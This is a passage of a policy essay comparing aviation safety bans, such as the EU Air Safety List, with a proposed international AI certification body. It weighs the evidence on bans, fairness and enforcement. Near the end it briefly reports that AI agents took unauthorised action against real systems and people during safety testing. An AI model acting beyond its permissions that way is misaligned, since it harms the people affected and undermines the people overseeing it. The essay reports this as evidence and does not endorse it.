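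The United States briefly adopted a rule with some of these features. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, a middle-tier country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalent chips over 2025 to 2027 before licence requirements applied. The Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), and withdrew it in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect (on the 15th). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the episode as a sign that governments are willing to make market access depend on verifiable compliance. The episode is weak support for the IAIO, though, because the United States chose the tiers itself and no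 international body audited how the countries regulated AI.

Parts of the 2023 procedure have since appeared separately. According to Nemko Digital's *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026), 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to promote collaboration and set governance standards. The second aim corresponds to the IAIO's standard-setting role. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes criteria for assessing how countries handle AI across borders, such as whether they have compliance reviews or market-access arrangements for foreign AI services, but a poor result does not close any market.

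Writers on AI also continue to borrow from aviation for other purposes. *Beyond Training* (2026), for example, draws on aviation's incident-reporting system, in which airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. No work on AI governance from 2024 to 2026 appears to discuss the EU Air Safety List.

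## Whether an airline-style ban would work for AI

The EU has banned airlines under common rules for 20 years, and the United States has rated foreign aviation authorities for longer. There is fair evidence that these sanctions cost money, weaker evidence that they improve oversight, and almost none that they prevent accidents. An AI ban would need to improve oversight and prevent accidents, because its purpose is to make dangerous models less likely.

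### What the bans have changed

The clearest figures on lost business come from the American programme. Diana Olivares, the head of Mexico's air transport chamber, estimated that the country's 2021 downgrade cost its airlines more than $1 billion in two years (Skift, 2023). Olivares speaks for the airlines, and much of the sum is probably growth they expected but did not get, because their existing flights could continue.

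In *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021) compared annual passenger numbers from 1994 to 2018 in six countries whose safety ratings the United States had downgraded and 12 that they treated as unaffected. After controlling for world output, prices and exchange rates, they estimated that a downgrade reduced passenger numbers by 22.7%. Their standard error implies a wide 95% range, from a fall of about 42% to a rise of about 3%.

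The estimated fall in passengers also looks too large. It covers both local and foreign airlines, while a downgrade mainly stops a country's own airlines from adding flights to the United States. Some of the fall may come from European bans. For example, the EU banned Indonesia's airlines within months of the American downgrade in 2007, and the estimate cannot separate the effects of the two sanctions.

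A 2015 study of the Philippines by Manuela and Vera tried to separate the effects of the American downgrade from those of the EU ban that followed. According to Sarmidi and colleagues' summary, the downgrade had little effect on aviation, but the ban reduced tourist arrivals and spending. Manuela and Vera put the total loss at about $450 million a year from 2008 to 2012, or 16% of tourism receipts, though this includes losses from before the EU ban began in 2010. Still, hotels and shops seem to have lost money too, which gives a government more reason to act than airline losses alone would.

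The main source on the list's effects on oversight is the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). Consultants hired by the Commission interviewed 44 people and collected 103 usable survey responses, including 71 from EU bodies and member states' authorities and 15 from aviation authorities outside the EU. They also studied Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia in depth, but chose them partly because all three had left the list, which skews the case studies toward successes.

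Kazakh officials and airlines said that the ban made air safety a political priority for several years, until reforms got the country off the list. Their account is plausible and matches what later happened in Kyrgyzstan. But the European Commission acknowledged that other bans had not led to ambitious reform, and that several countries listed in 2006 were still on the list in 2019. Seven countries had got all their airlines off the list by June 2018, while others had joined it. Fifteen countries were under a full ban in November 2009 (Werfelman, 2010, *Checking the List*), and 16 were in both April 2019 and June 2026.

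The Commission also cites ramp inspections, in which the average score for faults found on foreign aircraft fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.85 in 2009 and 0.65 in early 2018 (lower is better). Part of this drop could have come from the bans removing the worst airlines from the inspections. If nine airlines score 1 and a tenth scores 5, the average is 1.4. Once the EU bans the tenth, its aircraft stop arriving for inspection and the average falls to 1.0, although no airline has improved.

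The threat of a ban may improve safety more than bans themselves do. The Commission reports that only a small fraction of its investigations ended in a ban, often because the airline or its authority fixed the problem first. But it gives no count, and some investigations may have ended without a ban because the airline was already safe enough. The European Commission (2009) had reviewed the list once before, after three years, and called it "a success story from every angle". It was assessing its own policy both times.

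The evidence on accidents is the weakest. Trager and colleagues note that the number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They present this as a success of the ICAO system as a whole and do not attribute it to bans. They could not have done so, because the American ratings began only in 1992, and ICAO's universal audits and the EU list came later. In the almost two-thirds of the period before any of these existed, engines, navigation and pilot training all improved greatly.

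A proper test would compare accidents before and after a ban, both in banned countries and in similar countries that were not banned. The Commission's evaluation plan included the trend in accidents involving EU passengers from 2000 to 2016, but its published findings omit it. Even that trend would not have separated improvements in airline safety from the effect of keeping Europeans off airlines that remained just as unsafe for everyone else.

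### Complaints that the list is unfair

Of the 16 countries under a full ban, 12 are African, though African countries make up only 54 of ICAO's 193 members. The African Airlines Association complained in 2010 that the list had mainly damaged confidence in African airlines, which benefited their European competitors. Critics have made similar charges against the United States. One told Courthouse News that the US downgrade of Mexico was "a protectionist measure for the American market".

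The disproportionate effect on African states does not prove bias, because these states also score below the world average in ICAO's audits. The Commission replies that it asks only for compliance with international standards, which these countries have already accepted. That addresses the complaint about the standards, but not the complaint about who applies them. The EU makes its own judgment, and in Kyrgyzstan's case it kept a ban for years after ICAO had withdrawn its warnings. In the list's first 12 years, the committee of member state experts approved every Commission proposal unanimously. That may reflect careful preparation, but some experts told the consultants that they lacked information because they could not afford to attend all the hearings.

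Banned countries also told the consultants that a ban can make safety harder to pay for, because it raises an airline's insurance premiums and makes borrowing more difficult just when the airline needs money for repairs and training. Some wanted an early warning before the EU opened a formal investigation. The European Commission answered that it already holds confidential talks with authorities whose standards are slipping, and that EASA gives technical assistance to countries on the list or at risk of joining it.

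The Commission credits this assistance with getting several countries off the list and making others less inclined to retaliate. It did not compare countries that received assistance with those that did not, so the size of the effect is unknown. Running the committee cost the EU only about €2 million over ten years, while the banned countries had to pay for most of the improvements. An AI scheme that copied the ban without the assistance would probably keep the poorest countries out of the market for a long time.

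### What a ban puts at stake

A ban's direct force depends on how much the target earns in the places that enforce it:

revenue at risk = total revenue × share earned in enforcing markets

Suppose three firms each earn €100 million a year, and meeting the required standard would cost each of them €20 million a year.

| Firm | Share earned in enforcing markets | Revenue at risk | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
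| Airline that never flies to the EU | 0% | €0 | Accept the ban |
| Airline that earns a tenth of its revenue there | 10% | €10 million | Accept the ban |
| AI firm that earns half its revenue there | 50% | €50 million | Meet the standard |

The first airline may still lose something. The Commission found that a ban can harm an airline's reputation in other markets, and that some countries outside the EU unofficially copy the list. The second airline loses less than the value of its lost sales, because it saves the cost of fuel and crew on the routes it drops. An AI firm has already paid to train its model and saves mainly the cost of running it, so it probably loses more profit than an airline does for each euro of lost sales.

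The 50% figure that makes an AI ban look stronger than an airline ban depends on which countries take part. Suppose the AI firm is American and earns half its revenue at home, 15% in the EU and 35% elsewhere. An EU ban alone would put €15 million at risk, which is less than the cost of compliance. The amount would reach €50 million only if every other foreign market joined the ban. If the ban covered all firms from the firm's country, it would stay banned even if it met the standard.

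A ban on AI models would also harm the countries enforcing it far more than an airline ban does. Few Europeans notice the absence of an airline from Suriname, and a rival can take over a profitable route. A European company that had built its products on a banned model would have to rebuild them on another. The most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. If neither country had a certificate, both governments would know that enforcers had few good substitutes.

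### Where AI differs from aviation

Aviation had agreed standards for half a century before anyone systematically audited states against them. For AI, even the methods for checking a single company are new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Trager co-wrote, describes the standards for working with outside assessors as "nascent". Developers can still influence when an assessment happens and what the assessors publish. The paper sets out four levels of audit and describes the top two as infeasible for now, including the only one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. An audit's conclusions may also become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models.

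Many governments have little AI oversight to audit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which leaves out the United States and China, found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Of the 20 jurisdictions, only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

Supporters of the IAIO could answer that it would audit regulators, not models. It could check whether a regulator has legal powers, money and qualified staff even before scientists agree on how to test a frontier model, and the prospect of an audit might lead governments to create such regulators. This is a reasonable way to begin, but ICAO's results suggest that countries find it easier to pass laws than to enforce them, so early AI certificates would mostly reward countries for passing laws.

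A ban would also be harder to enforce at the border for AI than for aircraft. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can detain it, but a model can arrive as a download. If its developer has published the weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls would have to evolve. They add that running a model takes far less computing than training one, so many more people could use a banned model than could build it.

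A ban can still hurt a seller without stopping every copy of its model. Companies that sell AI need paying customers, contracts and usually a cloud provider, and regulators can act on all of these, much as the EU uses ticket sellers to reach passengers. Most hospitals and banks would obey. The ban would do little against criminals, or against a developer that gives its weights away and has no sales to lose. Some banned airlines moved their aircraft and staff to another country, and the Commission then investigated the successors. Evasion would be easier with AI because someone can modify a model and release it under a new name, whereas aircraft have serial numbers.

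A ban could also provoke retaliation. Before the common list existed, an airline banned by some EU countries flew to neighbouring countries and took its passengers the rest of the way by bus, while airlines from the countries behind the ban suffered reprisals. Acting together made the European countries less vulnerable. They have also rarely had to ban airlines from a country that could hurt them, and Russian airlines had already lost access to EU airspace when they were added to the list. The United States could do much more damage over an AI ban. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies.

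Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have aligned interests in aviation but "somewhat divergent interests" in regulating AI. They add that all five share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping dangerous AI away from smaller actors. If the United States and China helped found the IAIO, nobody would have to impose a ban on them at the start. But the IAIO would then have to audit its two most powerful members, and it is hard to imagine it failing either.

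The last difference seems the most serious for an AI ban. An EU ban keeps an airline's aircraft out of Europe, so they cannot crash there, but a banned AI model can still harm Europeans. Someone abroad could use it to attack a European company's computers or to design a biological weapon. A model may also cause harm before it is sold. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

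An AI import ban would protect people mainly by changing what happens in the developer's own country. Raising standards worldwide is also one of the Commission's aims in aviation. Withholding chips might work more directly, because it could prevent a dangerous model from being trained. An import ban would rely on economic pressure to improve foreign oversight, and the aviation evidence on whether such pressure works comes largely from countries chosen because they had succeeded.

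### AI restrictions and talks in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of the existing measures. Under its timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act's requirements apply to the model and the firm that supplies it, wherever the firm is based. An American developer can comply even if the United States has no similar law, and good regulation at home does not exempt it. This resembles EASA's scrutiny of individual airlines more than a country-wide ban, except that a developer does not need a permit before entering the market.

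Researchers disagree about how much the Act changes behaviour outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documents. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that keeping a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the first argument is right, even a large market will get better documentation but not safer models.

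National restrictions have been narrower. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app the next month. Both acted over how one firm's service handled personal data. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy and the app returned to South Korean stores in April, so a threat to market access can work when a single firm has a problem it can fix. Neither action removed the company's published model weights from the internet. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on national security grounds, again without assessing how China regulates AI.

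Chip export rules sort buyers by country. The United States has required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022 and later extended the requirement to other countries. Its officials consider whether the chips might help a foreign military or reach one through a middleman, not whether the buyer's government supervises AI developers well. In January 2026 the United States agreed to consider some sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. A government that controls access alone can change the terms when its trade or foreign policy changes.

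None of these measures tests a country's oversight of AI, and current diplomacy does not appear to be moving toward such a test. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Public accounts of the talks mention neither certification nor market access.

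On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, its aims are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could one day provide evidence for certifying countries, but the announced aims include no certificate and no trade penalty for a country that fails.
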